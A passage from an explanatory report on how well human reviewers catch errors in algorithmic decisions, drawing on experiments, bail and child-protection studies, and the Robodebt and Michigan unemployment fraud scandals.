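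The comparison shows that these profiles contained little useful information and that the model did only modestly better than someone who knew just the average, although a court couldn't use a person who gives every defendant the same answer. It would be unfair to blame the participants for missing errors that nothing in the file could have exposed.

People who use a model's predictions may not recognise their own limits. Green and Chen tested whether people relied on the model more when its predictions were better. They used two tasks and presented the prediction in five different ways for each, which gave ten comparisons. People relied on the model more when it was more accurate in only one comparison, and relied on it less in three. Participants' confidence didn't help to identify who was doing well either. Where it had any clear relationship with accuracy, the more confident people were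 less accurate.

On this evidence, people can't tell whether software's prediction about someone's future is right, at least not from a short profile. An agency that tells its staff to follow the software when it seems right and to use their judgement when it doesn't is assuming that they can.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

A reviewer may also believe a wrong output about one person and question the same output about another. In the earlier bail experiment, Green and Chen compared estimates for the same defendants from people who had seen the score and people who had not. They measured the score's influence on a scale where 0 means people ignored it and 1 means they adopted it completely.

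When the score was lower than people's own estimate, it had the same influence whether the defendant was Black or white. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. The gap was much wider in the later experiment, where people who saw the plain prediction gave a higher prediction about as much weight as their own estimate if the defendant was Black (0.50) and largely disregarded it if the defendant was white (0.12).

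Some of this was probably double counting. Black defendants in the sample had more previous arrests and convictions on average, and the model's score already reflected these. A participant who raised an estimate because of five prior convictions, and raised it again because of a high score, was counting the convictions twice. Double counting does not explain everything, because race was also directly associated with how much the score influenced participants in the earlier experiment.

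In *Human AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave participants a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. They wanted to distinguish automation bias from what they call selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned.

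None of the three studies found automation bias. The first to vary the teachers' ethnic background, with 904 participants, did find selective adherence, meaning that participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a minority that faces negative stereotypes. Whether the prediction came from software or from an expert made no significant difference.

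The 1,345 civil servants in the last study showed neither pattern. This is encouraging because they resemble Lund's caseworker more than online volunteers do. But the study took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm that produced discriminatory results. Civil servants who had been reading about the scandal for months may have been unusually alert to discrimination, so we can't tell from this study alone whether the result was due to their profession or to the news.

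These studies found no automation bias, but this does not contradict the cockpit experiment, because the researchers compared different things. Skitka and her colleagues compared people who had an aid with people who had none. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared an algorithm's advice with an expert's. If people follow wrong advice equally often from both, the second comparison shows no automation bias, even if many of them make mistakes. Similarly, Spatola reports from his own experiments that human expertise influences people more than algorithmic expertise does.

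Whether the official who believed a wrong prediction would also have believed a human expert hardly matters to the teacher, but it matters a good deal to the agency. An expert's mistake affects the cases she sees, while an error in software can affect every file.

Selective adherence could lead reviewers to correct errors less often for one group than for another. Risk scores may also change how officials weigh a decision. Green and Chen (2021) warn in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* that if public servants behave as the study's participants did, showing them risk scores would shift public policy without democratic debate.

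### Face matches without the software's verdict

Reviewers did better in an experiment on face recognition. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed pairs of photographs to 801 volunteers with no training in comparing faces. The US Department of Homeland Security paid for the work.

Face recognition software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches. The researchers took four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy and picked pairs of photographs that showed different people but that the software would have reported as a match. They sorted these pairs into three groups by the strictest threshold each pair could pass. Every volunteer saw 12 pairs from one algorithm: nine false matches (three from each group) and three true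 matches.

| How often software at this setting wrongly matches two different people | False matches the volunteers missed |
|---|---|
| Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% |
| Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 | about 10% |
| Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million | 21% |

(The middle figure follows from the sensitivity measures that Edakoth and colleagues published.) At the strictest setting, volunteers still caught about 79 per cent of the false matches, down from 91.5 per cent, and the share they missed more than doubled. In their discussion, the researchers write that detection "dropped by more than half" at that setting, which does not match their results.

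The decline occurs because a strict threshold removes false matches between people who look only vaguely alike and leaves those between people who look very alike. The reviewer therefore sees errors that a person is also likely to make.

A strict threshold is still much safer than a loose one. In a million comparisons between different people, the loosest setting would produce about 1,000 false matches and the strictest of these settings about ten. At the volunteers' miss rates, reviewers would miss roughly 90 of these at the loosest setting and two at the strictest. Both estimates are probably too high, because the researchers chose the most similar pairs in each group. The software accounts for nearly all of the improvement and the reviewers contribute less, so a police force that tightened its threshold could no longer assume that its officers caught nine errors in ten.

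The share of false matches that volunteers missed also depended on the algorithm. At the strictest setting, the published measures imply that it ranged from about 17 per cent for the best algorithm to about 29 per cent for the worst. A buyer who compared only the accuracy of the software would have seen little difference between these two.

The volunteers' vigilance also led them to miss a third of the true matches, either calling them different people or saying that they weren't sure. If their answers were final, the false override rate would be 33 per cent and, by the formula for review, review would reduce the total number of errors only if more than about a quarter of the matches were false. That overstates the problem, because the true pairs were among the hardest the researchers could find, and a police force could ask an officer who isn't sure to make further enquiries. Counting total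 errors also treats a lost lead as equal to a wrongful arrest, which is far worse.

### When the pair beats the better of the two

Agencies that buy these systems often hope that the reviewer and the software will make up for each other's weaknesses. To do so, the two together must do better than whichever is better alone. Doing better than the reviewer alone is not enough, because the agency could have achieved that by using the software without a reviewer.

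| Task | Person alone | Person with software | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated flight, events right out of 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 | 88 |
| Bail, earlier experiment, accuracy score | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| Bail, later experiment, accuracy score | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.803 |
| Loans, accuracy score | 0.757 | 0.802 | 0.823 |

In the flight simulator, people using the aid did about as well as the aid would have done alone. In the other three tasks, they did worse than the software alone. In all four tasks, people did better with help than on their own, so a vendor can truthfully claim that its product makes staff more accurate even when the product would be more accurate without them.

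Students in the flight simulator could have done better with the aid than they did. If they had relied on it for the 88 events where it was right and done as well as unaided students on the 12 where it failed, they would have responded correctly to about 95 events. The gauges were always accurate, so the students had the information they needed to do this. Participants in the bail and loan tasks had no such opportunity, because they had almost no information that the model lacked, apart from the defendant's race and sex, and no good way to tell which predictions to reject.

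A reviewer and the software together are therefore most likely to outperform the software alone when the reviewer has relevant information the software lacks and uses it, as Lund's caseworker could have done with the payslip. A judge given only the five facts the model uses doesn't have this advantage, though real judges usually know more.

Accuracy is only one of the things a court has to consider when it decides bail, so these findings don't make the software alone the right choice. Green and Chen list objections to relying heavily on risk scores, including the defendant's right to a fair process and discrimination that the scores can carry over from past data.

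### Why the results differ

Differences in what people could see explain a lot of the disagreement. Edakoth and colleagues withheld the software's verdict to avoid influencing the volunteers, so their figures measure how well people compare faces, not automation bias. They warn that reviewers at work often do see information from the algorithm, which could make them less likely to catch its errors. An officer whose screen shows "match" above the two photographs may well do worse than the volunteers did. DWP hides its model's risk rating from staff, which prevents the rating from influencing them.

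The frequency of errors also affects how people respond. Three quarters of the pairs the volunteers saw were false matches, which the researchers acknowledge may have made people readier to answer "different". In the flight simulator, the aid failed on 12% of events. A caseworker whose software is wrong once in 100 files confirms, on average, 99 correct recommendations between mistakes, and each one gives him a little more reason to expect the next to be correct.

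Improving the software could therefore weaken review by making errors rarer, so that reviewers stop looking for them, and by making the remaining errors harder to see. Edakoth and colleagues measured only the effect of the added difficulty, because every volunteer saw nine false matches whatever the threshold. Detection in a real high-security system could be below 79 per cent simply because errors are rarer there. How much lower is unclear, because none of these experiments varied the frequency of errors while keeping their difficulty the same.

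In Spatola's account of his own research, software that gave direct answers, rather than helping people deliberate, was associated with growing reliance over time. When it later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors. He gives no figures, so his account supports the direction of the effect but not its size. The finding is relevant to language models, which agencies tend to use for direct answers. Edakoth and colleagues think such models could also let a reviewer exchange much more information with the software than a score or verdict conveys, but they call for research on how conversation would affect how well the reviewer and the software perform together.

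In one version of Green and Chen's later experiment, participants who learned the real outcome after every prediction were less accurate than people who saw the same model without feedback. In bail cases, they did no better than people with no model. Each defendant had either broken the terms or not, so participants began to answer as if they had to be certain, and moved their estimates towards 0 and 100 per cent. On the first defendant, 43 per cent of them gave the same estimate as the model, compared with an average of 26 per cent over the other 39.

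That is a reason for an agency to be careful about how it gives feedback, but it doesn't show that feedback is useless. A reviewer learns little about whether a prediction of 30 per cent was sensible from hearing that the borrower repaid, but he can see exactly what he missed if the agency explains that an income was holiday pay, as the payslip on page four showed.

The stakes were low in all of the experiments with volunteers. Green and Chen paid a bonus of up to two dollars for accuracy, and the participants' predictions had no effect on whether anyone was jailed. Higher stakes could make people more careful, but they could also make people more reluctant to disagree with the software. A caseworker who overrides a correct fraud warning may have to justify the decision, while one who follows a wrong warning can blame the software. The pilots' behaviour doesn't show how higher stakes would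 affect people, because the pilots knew they were in a simulator.

### From the laboratory to the office

An agency can't use the 65 per cent from the cockpit study or the 79 per cent from the face-matching study as a measure of its own reviewers. Some differences between a laboratory and an office suggest that real reviewers would do better, and others suggest that they would do worse.

Reviewers in real cases can look for more evidence. A caseworker can telephone an employer, and a judge hears from a lawyer, but Green and Chen's participants had a paragraph about each defendant and could not ask questions. Experiments that fix the information in advance may underestimate good reviewers because they leave out the main thing a person can add.

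These experiments are short and involve strangers who never meet again, so they can't reproduce the pressures of a long-term job. The face-matching volunteers had no time limit and nothing else to do, and most spent up to ten minutes on 12 pairs, or up to about 50 seconds a pair. The flight experiment lasted little more than an hour. A caseworker reviews files for years, between telephone calls, with a target to meet. Spatola argues that in offices with productivity targets and managers who approve of standard answers, going along with the software becomes the reasonable thing for an employee to do.

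The choice of cases also limits the bail results. The researchers needed to know what each defendant did after release, so they had to exclude everyone whom a judge had kept in jail. Those are the cases where a wrong high score does the most harm. The loan data has the same gap, because it covers only people who received a loan.

Reviewers in offices work with this gap permanently. A lender finds out if a borrower it approved didn't repay, but never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. A caseworker who wrongly refuses benefits may learn of it only if the applicant appeals and someone tells the caseworker the result. In these experiments, the researchers knew or could look up which answers were wrong, but most agencies have nobody in that role.

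## Studies of reviewers in courts, child protection and public services

Officials override software far more often in some places than in others. In Kentucky, the typical judge rejected an official bail recommendation about two times in three. In Poland, job counsellors changed fewer than one in a hundred of the categories that software assigned to unemployed people. These rates do not show whether the officials or the software were right, and in real cases it is often impossible to find out directly which outputs were wrong.

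### Outcomes that nobody can observe

A judge who decides on bail is predicting whether a defendant will return to court and avoid arrest until the trial. Researchers can check that prediction against court records only if she releases him, since nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done. They call this the selective labels problem, because the decision they want to evaluate also determines which cases have a known outcome.

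Suppose software recommends releasing 100 defendants, and the judge jails 20 of them. Nobody can tell from the court's records whether all 20 would have fled, in which case she was right to override the software, or none would have, in which case she jailed 20 people needlessly.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used data on bail decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic region of the United States to estimate how many judges did worse than the risk score. The share could be anything from 0 to 98 per cent, depending on whether they assumed that no jailed defendant would have caused trouble if released or that every one would have.

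The studies below get round this problem in different ways, and each way limits what the study can show.

### Kentucky's recommendation for lenient bail

Kentucky has used risk scores for defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*. After an arrest, a court officer describes the case to a judge by phone, and the judge sets the terms of release within minutes. A law that took effect in June 2011 required judges to consider the score. It also recommended that they not require defendants at low or moderate risk to put up money to leave jail (money bail).

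In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) compared the state's bail decisions before and after the law. Judges changed how they set bail, but the number of people released rose only slightly, and over time judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new arrests also increased. Because Stevenson used caseload totals, she did not have to guess what any jailed defendant would have done if released, but her study can't show which overrides were mistakes. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that the median judge overruled the recommendation about two thirds of the time.

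Unlike the students in the simulated cockpit, these judges did not defer too much, but the recommendation did influence them. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found this by separating the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the score.

The recommendation for lenient bail covered defendants with 13 points, who counted as moderate risk, but not those with 14, who counted as high risk. After the law took effect, judges gave lenient bail to 16 per cent of defendants with 14 points, and the rate was 12.7 percentage points higher just below the cutoff. The recommendation accounted for only part of this gap, because the "high risk" label may itself make a judge stricter and defendants just above the cutoff were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences already existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting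 that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation.

Some judges may also have ignored the scores until the law required them to consider them. Albright estimated that judges had already used the scores in about 80 per cent of cases. Adjusting for the remaining cases puts the effect between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points, a rise of 30 to 40 per cent in lenient decisions for defendants near the threshold.

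Albright also looked at people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges should need little help from software to recognise such people as low risk, yet the rate of lenient bail for this group rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation shields the judge from some of the blame for mistakes. If a released defendant commits a crime, she can point out that she followed the state's advice. The opposite happened in Elish's accidents, where the operator took the blame for the technology. The figures fit Albright's explanation but don't prove it, since judges might also have felt that advice backed by a new state law deserved more respect than a number.

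The same score had different effects with and without a recommendation attached. An assessor who tests only the score's accuracy will miss this. Albright cites David Hausman's study of American immigration detention, in which release rates fell by half after the software stopped recommending release. The software's predictions changed at the same time, so the fall can't be attributed to the loss of that recommendation alone.

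### Why the same score helped white defendants more

In an earlier version of the Kentucky paper, Albright found that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores received lenient bail at similar rates. Afterwards, the rates differed by about 10 points, though the recommendation was identical.

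Black defendants had higher risk scores on average, so they would have received lenient bail less often than white defendants even if every judge had followed the recommendations. Albright calculated that this gap would have been 3.3 percentage points. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

Across Kentucky as a whole, judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often when the defendant was Black, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports. Most of this difference arose because judges differed from one another in how they responded to the recommendations, rather than because individual judges treated Black and white defendants with the same score differently. When Albright allowed for each judge's individual response to the recommendation, the racial difference shrank by 75 per cent and was no longer statistically significant.

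Across a state, Black defendants can benefit less than white defendants from the same advice even if no judge treats the two groups differently. This would happen if a judge in a mostly white county followed the recommendation 60 per cent of the time and a judge in a city with many Black defendants followed it 30 per cent of the time, each regardless of the defendant's race. Albright found a pattern like this. For every 10 percentage points by which a judge's share of Black defendants was higher, the judge's response to the recommendation was about 4.1 points smaller. Part of this may reflect a difference between rural and urban counties, because the relationship was no longer statistically significant once Albright accounted for which counties were rural.

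A court that checked each judge separately for unequal treatment would probably find little. It would have to compare judges with one another, and an agency with several offices would have to compare its offices. A defendant who stays in jail because of the county he was arrested in is harmed as much as one who stays there because a single judge treated defendants unequally.

### When judges override the algorithm

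Albright measured judges' decisions, which avoids the problem of missing outcomes but does not show whether the judges were right to disagree. Angelova and colleagues examined that question for bail decisions between 2016 and early 2020.

Each judge in the city studied received a report with a recommendation and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the defendant's risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The report also included information that the algorithm did not use, such as a detailed description of the charges and, in about 10 per cent of cases, a court officer's note of aggravating factors.

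The researchers needed to separate skill from leniency. A judge may override the software simply because she is willing to release more people, and that is a choice about values. So they compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80 per cent with the lowest scores:

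difference = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested again. The difference is zero for a judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does but uses a different cutoff. A positive difference means the judge's overrides made the predictions worse.

The second rate is difficult to estimate because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge jailed. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. In an invented example, judges who released 70 per cent of the defendants below a certain score saw 12 per cent get into trouble, judges who released 80 per cent saw 14 per cent, and judges who released 90 per cent saw 16 per cent. Extending this trend suggests that about 18 per cent would have got into trouble if a judge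 had released them all. The estimate depends on the trend continuing, so the researchers tried several methods of extending it and got similar results.

A 2025 study by Angelova and colleagues in the *Review of Economic Studies* compared judges' pretrial release decisions with an algorithm's. On average, the share of released people who missed court or were arrested was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of them did worse than it and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent could have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

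The better judges overrode about as often as the others, and they overrode similar scores for similar-looking defendants, so a court administrator could not have identified them from a log of overrides. Their backgrounds would have helped little, because they resembled their colleagues in age, politics and experience, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The better judges seem to have stood out because they used facts that the algorithm lacked. The researchers built a model that predicted each judge's decisions from the information in the score alone. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so the other information they considered must have been useful. The weaker judges did worse than the model of theirs. After another defendant was arrested for serious violence while on release, they jailed more low-risk people, with no detectable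 gain in safety. They also gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address.

In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. In a 2022 draft, Angelova and colleagues reported that the weaker judges' overrides widened the gap in release between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk, while the better judges' overrides generally narrowed it.

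Calling these judges weak assumes they were trying only to prevent misconduct. The city's law does limit them to that aim, and the results were similar when missed court dates and new arrests were measured separately. Where the law allows other aims, an override can be a deliberate choice rather than a failed prediction. In Virginia, judges who see risk scores at sentencing often give young offenders lighter sentences despite their high risk of reoffending, because courts have long regarded the young as less to blame.

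Angelova and colleagues cite research by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, who found that hiring managers with high override rates made worse hires. An employer that treats frequent overrides as proof of independent judgement may therefore be overlooking poor decisions.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge received a Public Safety Assessment score, which adds up points for nine risk factors. The judge decided the other cases without the score.

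Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed early data on 1,891 first arrests. Giving the judge the algorithm's score made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. The score may have led to milder decisions for women and stricter ones for men with high scores, but the researchers called this evidence only suggestive. They found little effect on racial differences in the decisions.

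Random assignment also provides a way to deal with missing outcomes. Suppose the judge sees the score in 1,000 cases and not in another 1,000. Because the cases were divided at random, both groups contain about the same number of people who would cause no trouble if released without cash bail. If the judge releases 700 of these people without cash bail in the group with the score and 680 in the group without it, she must have imposed bail unnecessarily on about 20 fewer people in the group with the score. The calculation doesn't require identifying those 20 people, but it does assume that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision, which is reasonable if they never see the score.

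A follow-up by Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), used this reasoning and found that the score did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the score would have made them worse. Random assignment alone doesn't settle the second comparison because the software never decided a case, so the researchers could only calculate a range of possible results.

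This finding and that of Angelova and colleagues, that most judges would have done better to follow the algorithm, can both be true because the studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues used the algorithm to rank defendants but kept the number released the same as the judge's. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool's actual recommendations, which used the cut-off its designers had chosen. A tool can rank people better than a judge and still recommend bail for too many of them. The courts and tools also differed, so neither result is a reliable guide to what would happen in another county.

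### Call screeners in Allegheny County

The best evidence that reviewers catch errors comes from a fault in the scoring software used by a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The hotline's screeners decide which reports to investigate, and since 2016 they have had a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk to the child. Reports with the highest scores are investigated by default, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to decide otherwise.

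For a time, the system miscalculated some of the data used to produce the score, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later worked out the correct scores and compared how screeners responded to correct and incorrect ones in real cases.

Screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when disagreeing required a supervisor's approval. They had the caller's account and could look up the family's history with the county, so a high score for a family with a minor allegation and little history would have looked odd.

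The researchers compared each displayed score with a corrected one, so they did not need to know what happened to the children. The fault acted as a large, accidental set of seeded errors. This gives stronger evidence of how reviewers behave at work than an experiment with volunteers who have nothing at stake.

The study shows that people can notice a miscalculated score, but not that they can tell when a properly calculated score is wrong about a family, because even the corrected score is only a prediction. Angelova and colleagues similarly note in their 2022 draft that the study can't show how much the screeners' discretion improved the accuracy of decisions. The screeners were less likely to follow miscalculated scores, but they didn't catch all of them and may still have followed many.

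*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined four years of decisions from the same hotline. If the county had acted on the algorithm alone, the share of Black children it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. With the screeners deciding, the difference was 9 points. In interviews, screeners said they looked at the whole situation and made allowances for things the algorithm handled badly.

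Human discretion widened the racial gap from 3.3 points to 9.3 in Kentucky but cut it by more than half in Allegheny County. Nobody can therefore assume that reviewers will make a system fairer or less fair.

The Allegheny comparison is partly hypothetical, since the county never meant the algorithm to decide by itself. A smaller gap in investigations also doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. Screeners may have spared Black families needless investigations, which would be a clear gain, or they may have missed children in danger, and the rates alone don't show which happened. The interviews support the more favourable reading, but people tend to see their own work favourably.

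A more recent trial measured harm to children directly. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports on a child-protection agency in Colorado that gave its screening teams risk scores for randomly chosen children. Fewer children later went to hospital with injuries when the teams could see their scores. Injuries appear in hospital records whether or not the agency investigated, so this outcome was available for both groups. The trial is good evidence that people can decide better with a score than without one, but it did not test whether they correct the score's mistakes.

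### Poland's profiling of unemployed people

From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, based on their personal details and their answers in an interview. Each person's profile determined what help they could get. People in the third profile, whom the software rated furthest from finding work, were eligible for very little.

A counsellor conducted the interview and could change the result. Counsellors did so in 0.58 per cent of cases, according to official figures published in 2015 by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The reasons counsellors gave for not changing the profile included lack of time, fear of trouble with their supervisors and a belief that the software was objective.

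The counsellors seem to have approved the software's results with little scrutiny. Their own explanations make that the most likely reading, but the figure doesn't prove it. Counsellors would also have made few changes if the system were very accurate. A counsellor who disliked a likely result could also have recorded an answer differently before the software ran, and a log of overrides would not record that. Nobody could easily check the accuracy of the profiles. Someone in the third profile who stayed out of work might have been hard to employ, or might have found a job with training that they couldn't get because of their profile.

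Poland's Supreme Audit Office criticised the system in 2018. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it the same year because the government had put in a ministerial regulation what should have been in a statute. The Tribunal objected to the legal basis, so its objection would have applied however well the counsellors had reviewed the results. Poland abolished the profiles in 2019.

### Spain's system for domestic violence

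Spanish police use a system called VioGén, introduced in 2007, when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire about the man, the woman and the violence, and the software estimates the risk that he will attack her again. The police base her protection on this estimate, with measures ranging from occasional phone calls to constant guard.

An external audit by the Eticas Foundation (2022) reported that officers kept the software's rating in about 95 per cent of cases. They could raise a rating but not lower it. This rule makes sense if the police consider a missed attack worse than unnecessary protection, and it limits the harm a careless officer can do. But officers had no way to record that they thought a rating was too high, so the override rate counts only cases where they thought it was too low.

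The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that VioGén had rated 55 of 98 women whose killings were examined in a judicial review at negligible or low risk. In those 55 cases, the software and the officers had both missed the danger or had too little information to act on. These figures don't give an error rate, because the system puts most women at the lower levels and nearly all of those women survive.

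The opposite mistake, rating the risk too high, is even harder to find. If the police guard a woman rated at high risk and her former husband stays away, either he was never going to attack or the guard stopped him. When a court refuses bail, evaluators cannot see what the defendant would have done if released. Police protection may also change the outcome, so an evaluator who counted every case without an attack as a false alarm would penalise the system for cases where protection worked.

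In 2025 the Interior Ministry introduced VioGén 2, which removed the lowest risk category. Women who would have been placed in that category now get at least some protection, whether or not the officer questions the software's rating. The change does not help a woman who needs a guard but whom the software and the officer both wrongly rate as low risk.

### Information, time and freedom to disagree

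The settings differ in what reviewers knew, how long they had and what happened if they disagreed.

| Reviewers | Information the system lacked | Time | Freedom to disagree | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky judges | Details of the case, heard by phone | Minutes | Wide | Median judge overruled the recommendation about two thirds of the time |
| Judges in the mid-Atlantic city | Full charges, officers' notes | Not measured | Wide | 10% of judges beat the algorithm; 90% did worse |
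| Allegheny call screeners | The caller's account | Enough to look up records | Supervisor's approval needed at the highest scores | Followed wrong scores less often than right ones |
| Polish counsellors | A conversation with the person | Too little, by their own account | On paper; some feared their supervisors | Changed 0.58% of profiles |
| Spanish police | A conversation with the woman | Not measured | Could raise the rating, not lower it | Kept about 95% of ratings |

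Freedom to disagree with a system did not by itself lead reviewers to override it well. The judges had the most freedom of any reviewers in the table, but most of those in the mid-Atlantic city used it badly. The Allegheny screeners had less, since they sometimes had to persuade a supervisor, but they still resisted wrong scores. Needing approval may have discouraged overrides based on a hunch, although the study did not test this. In Poland, disapproval from superiors seems to have discouraged nearly all overrides.

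Extra information did not guarantee good review either. Every group in the table knew something that the software did not, but the screeners faced a different kind of error. Their software had got facts about a family wrong, and they could check those facts in the records. The judges were reviewing a forecast about a stranger, and they could not have learned from the file that it was mistaken. Lund's refusal resembles the Allegheny cases because her payslip would have shown the error.

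This comparison can only suggest causes. The reviewers did different jobs under different laws, and the researchers measured different things. In Poland and Spain, they measured little more than override rates. The researchers never gave some reviewers more time or authority than others in the same office, so the studies can't show how much either would have helped.

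## Inquiries into harmful decisions and what the reviewers did

Official inquiries and lawsuits can reveal how an organisation reached its decisions, because investigators can demand internal documents and question officials under oath. Five scandals have left enough evidence to compare what the system produced, what the reviewer saw and for how long, whether the reviewer could change the result, and what anyone had assessed beforehand.

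In Australia's Robodebt scheme and much of Michigan's unemployment system, nobody reviewed decisions before they took effect. Like the Uber fine, these cases show how much harm unreviewed decisions can do, but they are not evidence that reviewers fail. That evidence has to come from cases in which a person signed off: other decisions in Michigan, Dutch childcare benefits, American arrests after false face matches, and a health insurer's bulk refusals.

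### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. As BTW Media points out, it used fixed rules and data matching, not AI. The Department of Human Services took a person's yearly income from the tax office, divided it by 26 and compared the result with the income the person had declared each fortnight. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* reports that the system automatically raised a debt if the figures did not match.

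Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, loses her job, and claims benefits from January to June. She truthfully declares no income for those 13 fortnights. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, so the system treats A$13,000 as undeclared income. The mistake would be obvious to anyone who read her payslips, as with Lund's holiday pay.

Staff handled the first cases by hand in 2015. The department moved the process online in 2016 and later brought more staff back. In the online version, no caseworker had to examine the evidence before the department demanded the money, and recipients had to prove they did not owe it. The scheme covered payments as far back as 2010–11, so some recipients needed payslips more than five years old.

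Tribunal members did review debts on appeal, but they could cancel only individual debts, not the income averaging rule that produced them. They rejected income averaging in numerous decisions, yet the scheme continued until 2019, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts.

In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the social services department had also warned that averaging did not fit the law, but the government went ahead anyway. Even an assessment that finds a fatal flaw does not protect people if those in charge ignore it.

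About 526,000 people received debt notices. The government stopped raising debts solely from averages in November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement worth about A$1.8 billion, mostly refunds and cancelled debts, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry set up in 2022, found that the averaging was inaccurate and unlawful.

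A caseworker who could ask for payslips and drop the debt would have caught many of Robodebt's errors, but one instructed to apply averaging would have repeated them. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who sums up the commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop", which is therefore only partly right. The commission also recommended that agencies publish their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them, which would have exposed the averaging.

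### Michigan's fraud findings, with and without an investigator

Michigan's unemployment agency launched its MiDAS computer system in late 2013. MiDAS compared people's claims with their employers' wage reports, and could decide by itself that someone had committed fraud and impose a penalty. FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016) reports that a state document described the system as designed to run without human intervention.

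Northern Express (2025) describes a claimant named Martin, whose part-time job paid her every two weeks. She reported half of each payment as her weekly income. Her employer reported what she had actually earned each week, and MiDAS classified the difference as fraud. It took her a year and a half to clear her name.

People had 30 days to contest a finding, and the state could take up to four times the disputed sum from their wages or tax refunds. Michigan's auditor general found that many had never received a notice and that only 8 per cent of fraud findings were upheld on appeal (Michigan Public, 2016).

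The agency stopped letting the computer decide in August 2015 and later went back over the old cases. The 93 per cent error rate that Crootof and colleagues cite comes from a partial review of 22,427 cases in 2016. The final figures, in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), put the rate for the computer alone somewhat lower:

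| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Both groups date from October 2013 to August 2015, so this is not a comparison of the system before and after the agency added human checks. The investigators may also have had stronger cases.

Investigators had handled almost 10,000 of the findings that the agency reversed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) explains why so many were reversed. By May 2017 the agency had re-examined 14,454 cases with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872. In 72 per cent of the reversals, staff involvement had not stopped the agency from spreading a person's wages evenly over a three-month quarter and treating the result as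 proof of work in weeks when the person claimed benefits. Reversals involving this practice, which the US Department of Labor later disallowed, made up about a third of all the cases re-examined.

In another 15 per cent of reversals, staff contacted the claimant and learned something new, which they might have learned by phoning before the accusation.

A reversal meant that the finding of fraud, which carried the heavy penalties, was wrong or unproven, but the person might still have owed money. Most people whose findings the agency reversed had received money they weren't entitled to, but had not meant to cheat. The agency also reversed the averaging cases unless the employer supplied weekly wage figures, which many employers failed to do.

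The agency said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay a further $20 million to settle a class action. Human checks brought a different problem, at least during the rush of pandemic claims, because they could leave honest claimants waiting for money they were owed. In December 2022 the agency had about 800,000 fraud investigations open and had made no payments in nearly 80 per cent of them, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential.

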